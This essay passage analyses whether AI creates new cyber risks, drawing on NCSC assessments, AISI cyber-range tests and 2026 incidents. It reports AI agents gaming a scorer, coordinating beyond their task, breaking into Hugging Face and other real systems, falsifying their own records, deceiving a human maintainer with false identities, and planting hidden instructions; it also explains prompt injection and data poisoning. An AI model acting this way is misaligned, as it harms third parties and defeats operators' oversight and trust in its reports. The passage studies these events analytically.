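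In 2024, the NCSC stated its central claim, that AI improves old techniques, without a likelihood phrase. In 2025, it called this "highly likely", which means 80% to 90% on the yardstick. That left a 10% to 20% chance that events would not follow this pattern, either because attacks did not increase or because AI created new threat vectors (ways for an attacker to reach a target).

The NCSC changed its view of where AI would help attackers most. In 2024 it graded the expected uplift from minimal to moderate to significant. It gave the "significant" grade only once, for novices who trick people or steal passwords, and qualified it with "from low base". For moving through a network after breaking in, it expected no uplift for novices and minimal uplift for everyone else. Help with malware and with exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) was only a "realistic possibility" for the most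 capable states. By May 2025 the agency judged that AI-assisted research into software flaws, and the development of exploits for them, would highly likely be the most significant development. Its main concern had moved within 16 months from deceiving people to exploiting software flaws. Both techniques are old, so the agency's overall conclusion could stay the same, but a company that had spent its whole budget on phishing defences in 2024 would have been badly prepared for the threat described in 2025.

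The earlier assessment also depended on the assumption that there would be no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", meaning AI advanced enough to transform society. The agency warned that such a breakthrough could have large implications for malware and for attacks on unknown flaws. The 2025 assessment contains no such assumption and warns that "technical surprise is likely". That warning is in some tension with its expectation of mostly familiar techniques, although a surprise could be a familiar technique that suddenly works much better.

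The agency also widened its scope. In 2024 it left out attacks on AI systems themselves. In 2025 it included them, and described AI connected to company data and equipment as an "additional threat vector" that attackers would almost certainly exploit, for instance through prompt injection. In the same assessment, the agency said that AI will not create novel threat vectors. The two statements are compatible because the one about novel vectors concerns attackers who use AI, while the warning concerns attackers who target it. Quoting only the statement about novel vectors leaves out half of the assessment, much as the headline of the UK government's 2023 paper leaves out half of that paper.

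In 2025 the NCSC was almost certain that a "digital divide" would open between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that do not. It saw only a remote chance, 5% at most, that everyone would have AI for defence by 2027. The claim that known defences still work therefore holds only for organisations that have installed them.

By 2026 the agency was naming countries and targets. Constantin reports that it called China the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure and Russia the most audacious current cyber threat. In June, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, Horne had given the agency's assessment that attackers would "likely" use AI by 2028 to exploit known vulnerabilities in old technology at scale. Secondary accounts differ on whether AI-powered malware is "likely" (techUK) or "highly likely"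 (Constantin) to feature in a ransomware attack on infrastructure, and these are different bands on the yardstick.

Other governments have taken a similar view. On 22 June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, issued a joint statement on advanced AI models. According to *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the agencies expected the models to increase cyber risk over the coming months and to reshape both attack and defence. They had already seen AI make intrusions more efficient by helping attackers to identify weaknesses. The statement therefore also describes AI as amplifying an existing threat, and four governments besides the UK's endorsed it. But the UK helped write it and the allies share intelligence, so it adds less independent support than the number of signatories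 suggests.

### What the NCSC saw in real attacks

The annual review records that in the year to 31 August 2026, the NCSC's incident team received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant. Most successful attacks relied on known flaws in internet-connected systems, stolen credentials or deceiving staff. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began with exploitation of a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account or exploitation of a remote service.

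techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* (2026) highlights the review's most relevant finding on whether AI creates new risks. Attackers were using AI in real incidents, but the NCSC saw no case in which it had made a new class of attack possible. Even intruders linked to foreign states often got in through flaws that had an available fix the victim had not installed in time. State hackers are the most able to invent new attacks, so their reliance on old flaws supports this view more than a similar finding about petty criminals would.

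Familiar attacks can still be very expensive. The review cites an estimate from government research that malicious cyber activity costs UK organisations £14.7 billion a year. The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover reported about £196 million in direct costs from a single attack in 2025. The NCSC thought the attack had contributed to the UK's low economic growth of 0.1% in the third quarter of that year.

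The totals are limited evidence of AI's effect. In 2024 the NCSC wrote that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of cyber operations would indicate that attackers had learned to use AI effectively. But a rising count would not separate the risk added by AI from other causes, and one year's total does not show a trend.

The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), posted on the agency's website on 24 November 2026, provided more specific evidence. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency gave no figure for this rise, and the 1,831 reports in its annual review cannot be used to check it because the review period ends on 31 August.

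The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that connect an AI model to ordinary hacking tools so that it can plan an attack, read the results and try something else. Security professionals built them to test their clients' defences. Criminals combine them with cheap open models or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. The most prominent framework was Artex, which was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, the security firm Infrawatch counted 10,848 services running such frameworks on 8,105 host computers. The count does not separate criminals from professionals doing legitimate tests.

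The NCSC listed several advantages that these frameworks have over a human attacker without them: they work faster, search exhaustively, learn from failure immediately and cost little to run in large numbers. Yet the agency wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that the tools the agents use give a typical attacker no new capability. It also said that the frameworks contribute to "an uplift in capability", which seems to contradict this. The agency probably meant that any hacker could already download each tool, but an agent that runs all of them continuously achieves more than the hacker would. For example, an agent can find an exposed access key in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years.

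The NCSC added that established good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Its advice included checking what the organisation exposes to the internet, limiting how many requests an account can make, and planting "honeytokens", such as false credentials, where no legitimate user would look. Honeytokens work particularly well against an agent that searches everything, because the thoroughness that makes the agent dangerous also leads it to the false credentials.

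Defenders can use AI too. According to techUK, the NCSC used frontier AI to look for vulnerabilities in government code in a pilot called Project DROMOS, and found hundreds of potential issues. But David Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, thought AI would probably benefit attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defences were not mature enough to rely on.

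ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026) describes one case that fits this view well and another that fits it less well. In the first, the security company CrowdStrike found that Vapor Panda, a group linked to China, had used AI agents to support attacks on more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days. This is a clear case of amplification because the attacks stand out for their speed and number of victims. In the second, Ukrainian authorities identified malware called LameHug, which they linked to the Russian hacking group APT28, that used a language model to generate its attack commands. Malware has always carried out commands, but attackers used to write them in advance, so whether LameHug is a new class of attack depends on how broadly the classes are defined.

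### Attacks that nobody notices

The main objection is that the NCSC's figures may be most likely to miss new kinds of attack, because they include an attack only if somebody notices it, somebody reports it and an analyst assigns it to a category.

Suppose, hypothetically, that in one year 90 intrusions use familiar methods and defenders notice 80% of them, while ten use an unfamiliar method and defenders notice only 10%. The agency will learn of 72 familiar intrusions and one unfamiliar one, and conclude that about 1% of intrusions use unfamiliar methods when the true share is 10%. The AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC knew about may likewise have been the clumsier ones. It described the activity of the November frameworks as noisy and therefore easy to detect, and warned that this might change if later frameworks were designed to prioritise stealth.

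Even when defenders notice an attack, the category they assign it to can obscure what is new about it. "Exploitation of a public-facing application" covers both a criminal using a flaw that the victim should have fixed three years ago and an AI system discovering a flaw nobody knew about, so the figure of 88% would be the same in either case. It can also be hard to establish whether an attacker used AI at all. After an attack disrupted services at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions in November 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI tools appeared to have enabled it. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) points out that the government had not publicly identified the tools or methods, and the government's view was not a completed forensic finding.

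Defenders of this view can fairly reply that the NCSC's assessments draw on classified intelligence, industry knowledge and academic work as well as victims' reports. Many attacks are also noticeable, since a ransomware gang has to contact its victim to collect the money and a power cut is hard to overlook. A wholly new kind of large-scale harm would therefore probably attract attention, even if analysts misclassified it at first. Espionage is the important exception, because victims do not notice successful spying.

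There is also an economic reply, which I think is the strongest.

Attackers use old openings because these are plentiful and take little effort to exploit, so the same pattern would appear even if defenders noticed every attack. But this means only that attackers have not needed new methods. It does not show what they could do if organisations closed the familiar openings. A controlled test, unlike incident data, can begin to answer that question.

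### The "major step change" of December 2026

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges and has AI models attack them. The NCSC responded to the latest results on 1 December 2026 in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, a post by its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh.

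The new range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional firm that produces sensitive commercial research. AISI designed it with the NCSC to follow many good security practices and, unlike in earlier ranges, planted no route for the attacker to find. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports results for three OpenAI models that AISI tested with their cyber safeguards switched off. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The median solution cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and the fastest solution took 5 hours and 18 minutes. AISI reported that both successful models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its ranges before.

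The test was easier than a real attack in important ways. Zero Energy had no security team watching it, no cloud systems and no real users, and it was smaller than most company networks. A configuration mistake also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended, though no login credentials. Haigh wrote that the results did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* (2026), he also noted that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. The NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of UK company networks, especially those that fall short of its recommended standards. That phrase does not match any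 single band on the yardstick.

The result most weakens the claim about obstacles. In January 2024 the NCSC expected exploit development and movement through a network to keep relying on human expertise in the near term. By December 2026 a model could supply enough of that expertise to take over a well-defended simulated network for less than the price of a cheap laptop. The result is also relevant to the agency's 2025 forecast that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027. The physical obstacles to making a weapon are unaffected, since the test involved only computers.

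The claim about familiar weaknesses still holds, but it now seems to describe attackers' habits more than the limits of their abilities. If companies fix the easy weaknesses, an attacker with one of these models may look for harder ones instead of giving up. This does not establish a new class of attack, because an attack route that nobody planted can still consist of ordinary mistakes linked in an unexpected order.

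Haigh again concluded that the tools and standards to protect the UK already exist. "What is new is the urgency", he wrote. The NCSC now wants organisations to fix vulnerable internet-facing systems within hours instead of days, and it regards any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. It also expects attacks by such models to be detectable, but Zero Energy had no defenders, so the test provides no evidence for or against this. Organisations may find out soon, because the NCSC expects open models to reach comparable capability during 2027.

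## The view that AI creates risks of a new kind

The NCSC's finding that AI had not made any new class of attack possible was about what people do with AI. Most of those who think AI creates new kinds of risk argue instead that an AI system can do serious harm without anybody intending it, that attackers can exploit AI systems in ways that do not work on ordinary software, and that a flaw in one widely used model could make many organisations fail at the same time. The first claim is about the source of the harm and the second is about the method, which are two of the four senses of "new". The third claim fits those senses less neatly and has the least evidence behind it.

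In 2023 the claim about unintended harm was mostly a forecast. Annex A listed harm from interacting AI systems among its future risks, and the loss-of-control group at Bletchley thought current systems were relatively easy to control. Since July 2026 there has been a well-documented case of such harm.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, without being told to, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. The test was ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which each agent receives software with a known flaw and must use it to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these exercises and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet.

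The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. They found that from 8 July some agents left messages for one another on an improvised message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of a single internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

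The attack began with exercises that had no solution. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and those 198 made up 93% of the exercises discussed on the board. The agents soon deduced their flags without using the flaw. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym, and they wrote in their reasoning that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. They looked for a way to deceive the scorer, and broke into Hugging Face partly to find out how the scorer worked.

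OpenAI's version of the scorer did not run that check. The agents could have earned full marks by submitting the flags they already had, so the attack didn't help them achieve even their own goal.

Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the agents were looking for the answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to understand the scorer, partly because many were already confident that their exercise had no legitimate solution. OpenAI still called the search for solutions online a primary motive. In both explanations, the damage to Hugging Face was a by-product of trying to pass a test.

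The agents were also organised. One of them gave out hundreds of assignments, and others persuaded agents near the end of their runs to try experiments that might help the rest, at the risk of failing their own exercise. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it. Many did so after writing that it was outside their task or unethical. One agent paused because it had no permission to attack a real company, then carried on when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data.

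The known damage was limited. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions and found that the agents had accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently related to hacking tests. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. Over the next six days, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, 11 days after the message board began, and the company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

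Whether this was a loss of control depends on what it means to be unable to stop a system readily. OpenAI began shutting down the test runs once it understood what was happening, which suggests it could have done so earlier. But for 11 days, nobody who could have stopped the agents knew about the problem. The incident does not meet the stricter definition that Bengio and colleagues use, because there was a clear path to regaining control throughout.

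### What the investigators could not establish

METR had good evidence of what the agents did and wrote, but much less evidence of why the model behaved this way. It could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. The terms of the investigation also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed broader investigations for such cases, in which outside researchers would also examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would address the cause.

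OpenAI did offer an explanation, in which it identified four patterns: agents cheated to get a higher score, persisted with exercises that seemed impossible, communicated without authorisation, and adopted one another's goals. It found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. This makes the explanation plausible, but it comes from OpenAI's analysis of its own model, which METR did not check.

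METR's roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, were also far too much for three people to read, so METR gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misrepresented some of what it read. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified parts of the record of what they did. All the cases METR found were small tests meant to deceive the automated scorer, not people, but more successful falsifications would also have been harder to find.

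It is also not known outside OpenAI how far the attack would have gone. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators METR had identified. METR suspects that an external process ended their runs but does not know what it was.

### Similar cases at Anthropic and AISI

Incidents like the one OpenAI disclosed have also occurred in tests by its competitor Anthropic and by AISI, the UK government's testing body, so a single badly trained model is probably not the explanation. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 earlier test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, the first of them in April. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had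 noticed. AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, according to its *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extent | About 700 agents | 6 of 141,006 runs | 10 of 122 runs |
| Internet access | Not permitted | Open by mistake, though the prompt said there was none | Open by design |
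| Main model | Internal research model | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model | Mythos 5 |
| Known result | Intrusions at Hugging Face and OpenAI itself | Intrusions at three organisations | Most serious attempts failed |

The run counts for Anthropic and AISI do not give comparable failure rates. Anthropic searched many ordinary tests for rare exceptions, while AISI left internet access open and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. Most of AISI's 19 recorded actions also came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

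That effort is still the most striking of these cases. The agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to pressure a human volunteer into approving it. The volunteer refused. AISI had not told the agent to deceive anyone, but Out-Law notes that it had not told the agent what was forbidden on the internet either. A mistake in some runs also made the exercise appear unsolvable by permitted means. This does not fully explain the behaviour, since agents acted similarly in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed. AISI remains unsure when the agent understood that its targets were real. It called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new".

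In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK notes that this does not mean 80 successful attacks, and that no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the state was singling out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had found, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* adds that AI companies often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. The number of public cases is therefore a poor measure of how often companies lose control of their agents.

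### New source or ordinary accident?

The best reply to this view is that companies have always had accidents with powerful machinery, and that software has run out of control before. Existing theories of risk were enough to explain two earlier software failures. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself across the early internet far more often than he had intended and slowed thousands of computers. In 2012 faulty trading software at Knight Capital, an American broker, sent out large numbers of unintended orders and lost the firm more than $400 million in under an hour.

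Much of the evidence from 2026 supports this reading. Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, because it had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, dismissed "science fiction fantasies" about the Hugging Face attack, and in Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) he calls it "the predictable result" of a culture that put growth before safety. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted missing several earlier signs, dating back to late May. OpenAI also found that the monitoring it already used elsewhere would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Running the same exercises with the instructions and software that surround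 the public version of ChatGPT could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

All of this matters for blame and prevention, but it does not settle whether the source of the harm was new, because an event can be both foreseeable and unprecedented. For example, people familiar with locomotives could presumably have foreseen the first fatal railway accident.

The older cases also lack some of the features that made the 2026 incidents difficult. Morris's worm followed a fixed procedure, and Knight's software repeated one mistake very quickly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found flaws that nobody had known about, changed their approach when something failed, and divided the work among themselves. Agents assigned separate exercises took up a common project that none of their operators had set. Unlike a broken valve, agents can recruit other agents and tamper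 with the instruments used to monitor them.

Human staff under pressure to meet a target also sometimes collude, falsify records and tell themselves that it is justified, so the closest precedent may be misconduct at work rather than an industrial accident. But misconduct requires a person who intends it, whom an employer can dismiss or a court can punish, and there was no such person in July 2026. OpenAI had an accident, while Hugging Face had to respond to something that behaved in most respects like a skilled group of intruders. This combination does not fit easily into the UK's 2023 definitions, because a "threat" requires an actor with intent and Annex B's discussion of unintended risks does not cover an adaptive opponent.

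Anthropic's cases are weaker evidence of novelty. Its models used basic techniques and mostly treated their targets as part of the exercise. One of the three models stopped when it concluded that a target was real. Opus 4.7, however, continued after recognising that it had reached a real system, which is harder to explain by a configuration mistake alone. In two of its four runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

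A new source of harm is not necessarily a large one. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal view, the attack was "a major warning shot" and might be the last. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, puts the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe at close to zero, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). His company was the victim but also depends on the open distribution of AI models, so he has reasons both to stress the risk and to play it down. The investigation does not establish either view, because a break-in by 700 agents at one company is not enough to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

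### Why instructions and data are hard to separate

The case for a new method of attack rests on how language models read. A model receives its input as one long sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The developer's rules, the user's request and any document that the model has to read all go into that sequence. The model then calculates a probability for each possible next token, given everything before it:

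$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_t)$$

Nothing in this expression distinguishes tokens that are instructions from tokens that are material to read. Developers add markers to show where each part begins, and they train models to give priority to the developer and the user. These measures make a model less likely to follow instructions in a document, but do not rule it out.

Prompt injection exploits this weakness. Suppose an insurance company uses an AI assistant that reads claims and can approve small payments. A dishonest claimant adds a sentence to the claim telling the assistant to approve the payment. A human clerk would find the sentence odd, but the assistant may treat it as an instruction. The claimant could also hide the sentence in a web page that the assistant consults, where the company's staff may never see it.

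For decades, attackers have exploited a similar problem in websites by typing database commands into forms, hoping that the database would run them. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending their own command and the form's contents to the database separately, so that the database never treats the contents as a command. Language models have no equally complete defence, because people want them to interpret what they read, including instructions. An assistant that could not recognise an instruction in a letter, for example, would be unable to tell its user what the sender wanted.

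Partial defences help, but a persistent attacker can get past them. If a filter catches 99% of hostile instructions and an attacker tries 500 different ones, the chance that at least one gets through is $1 - 0.99^{500}$, or about 99.3%, assuming the attempts are independent. It is safer to limit what an assistant can do after reading a stranger's text, for instance by requiring a person to approve every payment. That is an old security principle, so a new method of attack does not always require a new defence, but somebody has to recognise that letting an assistant read a letter is now a security risk.

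Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker alters some of the material from which a model learns so that the finished model makes errors that suit the attacker, perhaps only when a certain phrase appears. Developers collect much of this material from the public web, to which anyone can contribute. A prompt injection usually affects one assistant during one task, whereas poisoned training data can affect every copy of the model. Poisoning is also hard to find afterwards. If a criminal tampers with ordinary software, a reviewer can in principle locate the changed lines of code, but a model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that no one wrote by hand, and no single number contains the sabotage.

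Prompt injection has a precedent in confidence tricks, since a fraudster who talks a clerk into making a payment also uses words to cause an unauthorised action. But clerks respond differently to the same story, and one who becomes suspicious can warn the others. Copies of the same model are likely to respond to the same text in much the same way, so an attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it until someone changes the model or its permissions.

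The 2026 incidents suggest that agents can exploit this weakness in other systems as well as be affected by it themselves. The agent in AISI's tests tried to plant hidden instructions where other companies' AI coding tools might read them. At OpenAI, an agent obeyed the "GO" message, treating text from an unauthorised source as permission. This was not a prompt injection in the usual sense, because no outside attacker wrote the message. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust such instructions. The training should make the error rarer, but it does not give the models a separate channel for instructions.

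### One model in many organisations

Shared dependence on a few models can make a disaster much more likely without changing the average amount of harm. Suppose 100 hospitals each use an AI model to decide which patients are most urgent, and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. On average, one hospital fails each year. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more hospitals fail in the same year is less than one in ten million. If all 100 use the same model and the failure comes from a flaw in it, there is a 1% chance each year that they all fail together.

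The average is one failure a year in both cases, but each failure does more harm when all the hospitals fail together, because patients cannot go to another hospital. A calculation that multiplies the number of failures by a fixed loss would not reflect this difference. In practice, hospitals would add their own checks and staff would overrule the model, so the real risk would lie somewhere between these extremes.

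METR's findings provide some indirect evidence that copies of a model make the same mistakes. Most of the agents on the message board were copies of the same research model, and more than 90% of those already active there joined the attack. But they also had similar exercises and were reading one another's messages, so the result does not separate the effect of a shared model from the effect of persuasion. Copies of a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, so using a different model was not a reliable safeguard.

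Hugging Face ran into a different kind of dependence when it tried to investigate the attack. Its co-founder Thomas Wolf said in Helsinki that the safety restrictions on commercial models had prevented the company from analysing it, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. The company tried several models before switching to an open one that it could adapt and run on its own computers. Developers impose these restrictions to stop criminals from getting help with hacking, but in this case the restrictions obstructed the victim. The failure was small and there was a workable alternative, but it shows that buying from more than one supplier helps little if they all have the same restrictions.

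Simultaneous failure is not new. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals around the world on the same day. Those crashes were obvious, and CrowdStrike's customers knew within hours that they had a common problem. An AI failure could instead look like normal operation. A model that consistently underestimates one illness would keep giving fluent, plausible answers, and each hospital might see too few cases to notice. None of the 2026 incidents is a large-scale example of this, so the argument still rests more on reasoning about how people use models than on recorded harm.

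### How two official classifications treat new risks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks by how the harm comes about. Malicious use includes criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks, which arise from the widespread use of AI, include effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions. A category can contain both old and new risks. For example, fraud and prompt injection can both be malicious use, but only prompt injection needs a language model to attack.

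The scheme is useful for the Hugging Face incident because it separates cause from effect. A malfunction caused the cyberattack, so an official who looked only at cyberattacks by hostile people would miss it. Shared dependence is less visible, because the 2026 edition discusses only jobs and human autonomy under systemic risks, whereas the 2025 edition had a section on market concentration and single points of failure.

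NIST's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), a guide for organisations that build or use the technology, lists 12 risks, including false output, privacy, harmful bias, information security and problems with components from outside suppliers. NIST describes all 12 as "novel to or exacerbated by" generative AI, but does not say which are new and which are exacerbated. Sorting them would be difficult because a single entry can include both kinds. The information security entry, for example, covers the help that AI gives hackers, which is mostly amplification, and the larger attack surface that AI systems create, which includes exposure to prompt injection and data poisoning. In its entry on bias and homogenisation, NIST also warns that a widely used model can become a single point of failure, because models that share a foundation may produce the same errors.

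A company that has to protect itself against every risk on NIST's list doesn't need to know which are new and which are amplified, but anyone assessing the UK's 2023 judgement does. The list is not evidence that all 12 risks are new, or that none are. It also has no entry for an agent that acts outside its authority. NIST included only risks with an existing base of evidence and left out speculative ones from more advanced systems. In July 2024, an attack like the one on Hugging Face was still speculative.

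## The view that enough speed and scale changes the kind of risk

A third view holds that a harm can be both a stronger version of something familiar and something new, because every defence has a limit beyond which more of the same attack produces a different result. For example, a two-metre flood wall keeps a town dry when the river rises by 1.9 metres, but the same river floods the houses when it rises by 2.1 metres.

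Brundage and colleagues allowed for this view in 2018, when they listed changes in the typical character of threats separately from the expansion of existing threats and the introduction of new ones. The argument can hold even if attackers do nothing original, but only if there is a limit to the speed or volume of attacks that defences can handle, attacks are already close to that limit, and defenders can't raise it in time.

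### A queue near its limit

Suppose a company's security team can resolve 100 incidents a day on average. It works around the clock on one incident at a time, and both the arrivals and the time each incident takes are random. In the simplest model of such a queue, the average time from an incident's arrival to its resolution, in days, is

$$W = \frac{1}{100 - a}$$

where $a$ is the average number of arrivals a day and is below 100.

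| Incidents a day | Average time to resolution |
|---|---|
| 50 | 29 minutes |
| 80 | 72 minutes |
| 95 | 4.8 hours |
| 99 | 1 day |
| 120 | No stable average, as the backlog grows by about 20 a day |

Going from 50 incidents a day to 80 adds 43 minutes to the average time. A further rise to 99, an increase of less than a quarter, makes the average 20 times longer, because a team that is almost always busy has little time to catch up after a bad hour. At 120 a day, about 600 incidents are waiting after a month. If arrivals then fall back to 80, the team needs another month to clear them.

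The four-factor formula for expected harm multiplies the number of attempts by the chance that each succeeds, which treats the two as independent. But when the team's queue is overloaded, more attempts raise the chance that each succeeds. An intruder whom the team would have removed within an hour then has days to look for valuable data, so a small rise in attempts can cause a large rise in harm.

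A real team would take the most serious incidents first instead of working through the backlog in order, and it would ignore some of the others. Its managers might also hire people or buy better software. The limit is therefore less strict than the formula suggests, and defenders can raise it. But never examining an incident is a different outcome from resolving it late.

### More flaws than people can repair

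There is unusually good data on the queue of software flaws waiting to be repaired. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding flaws, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose maintainers are often volunteers. By 22 May it had found 23,019 possible flaws and reported about 530 serious ones to maintainers, who had repaired 75. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to repair, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design repairs.

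Many of those reports were only a few weeks old in May, so the low number of fixes was unsurprising. The gap between findings and fixes has widened since. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the researcher Patrick Garrity, tracks Anthropic's public record of its findings. Between 8 September and 2 November, the number of findings rose by 11,813, to 37,966, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15, to 217.

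These figures make the backlog look worse than it is. Most of the findings are only candidates. By October Anthropic had manually reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Anthropic also thinks it misses some repairs that maintainers make without announcing them. Some findings are duplicates or mistakes. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 reports did not describe vulnerabilities and that six described minor ones.

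False alarms still take up maintainers' time, because someone has to read each report before rejecting it. Security analysts have the same problem with code that supposedly shows how to exploit a flaw. Peterson (2026) writes in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that VulnCheck's team had reviewed more than 17,800 such items by mid-August, compared with just over 20,000 in all of 2025. The team most often rejected code repositories because they contained no exploit code. A large volume of worthless material can therefore overload a review queue even when no attacker is involved.

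The organisations that install repairs also have a backlog, and they were falling behind before Mythos Preview existed. The 2026 edition of an annual data breach study by the telecoms company Verizon covers more than 13,000 organisations. CyberScoop reports that they fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those that attackers have used, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to fully repair a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. Security Point Break (2026) reports from the same study that organisations fixed about 30% more instances of these flaws than in the previous year, but the number of instances rose by 78%, from 296 million to 527 million.

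One would expect more repairs, longer waits and a larger backlog from a queue at or beyond its capacity. As CPO Magazine (2026) points out, AI models released in 2026 cannot be the cause, because the study's data end in October 2025. This timing weakens the claim that AI will push defenders over a limit. If many organisations had already passed that limit, many more flaws will lengthen their backlogs without changing the kind of problem they face.

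Rapid7 (2026), a security company, counted 8,539 disclosures of serious flaws in the second quarter of 2026, twice as many as a year earlier. The increase is real, but counts of published flaws overstate it somewhat because more organisations may now issue the official identifiers, according to Zero Day Clock, a public tracker.

### Attackers who arrive before the patch

Speed can defeat a defence even if the number of attacks stays the same. Let $P$ be the number of days after a patch's release that a company takes to install it, and $E$ the number of days after release that attackers take to start exploiting the flaw. The company is exposed for

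$$\max(0,\ P - E)$$

days. A company that patches in 14 days has no exposure if exploitation takes 30 days. If exploitation takes three days, it is exposed for 11. Attackers could have gone from 60 days to 30 without the company noticing any difference, since its routine would still have protected it completely. The harm begins only when $E$ falls below 14.

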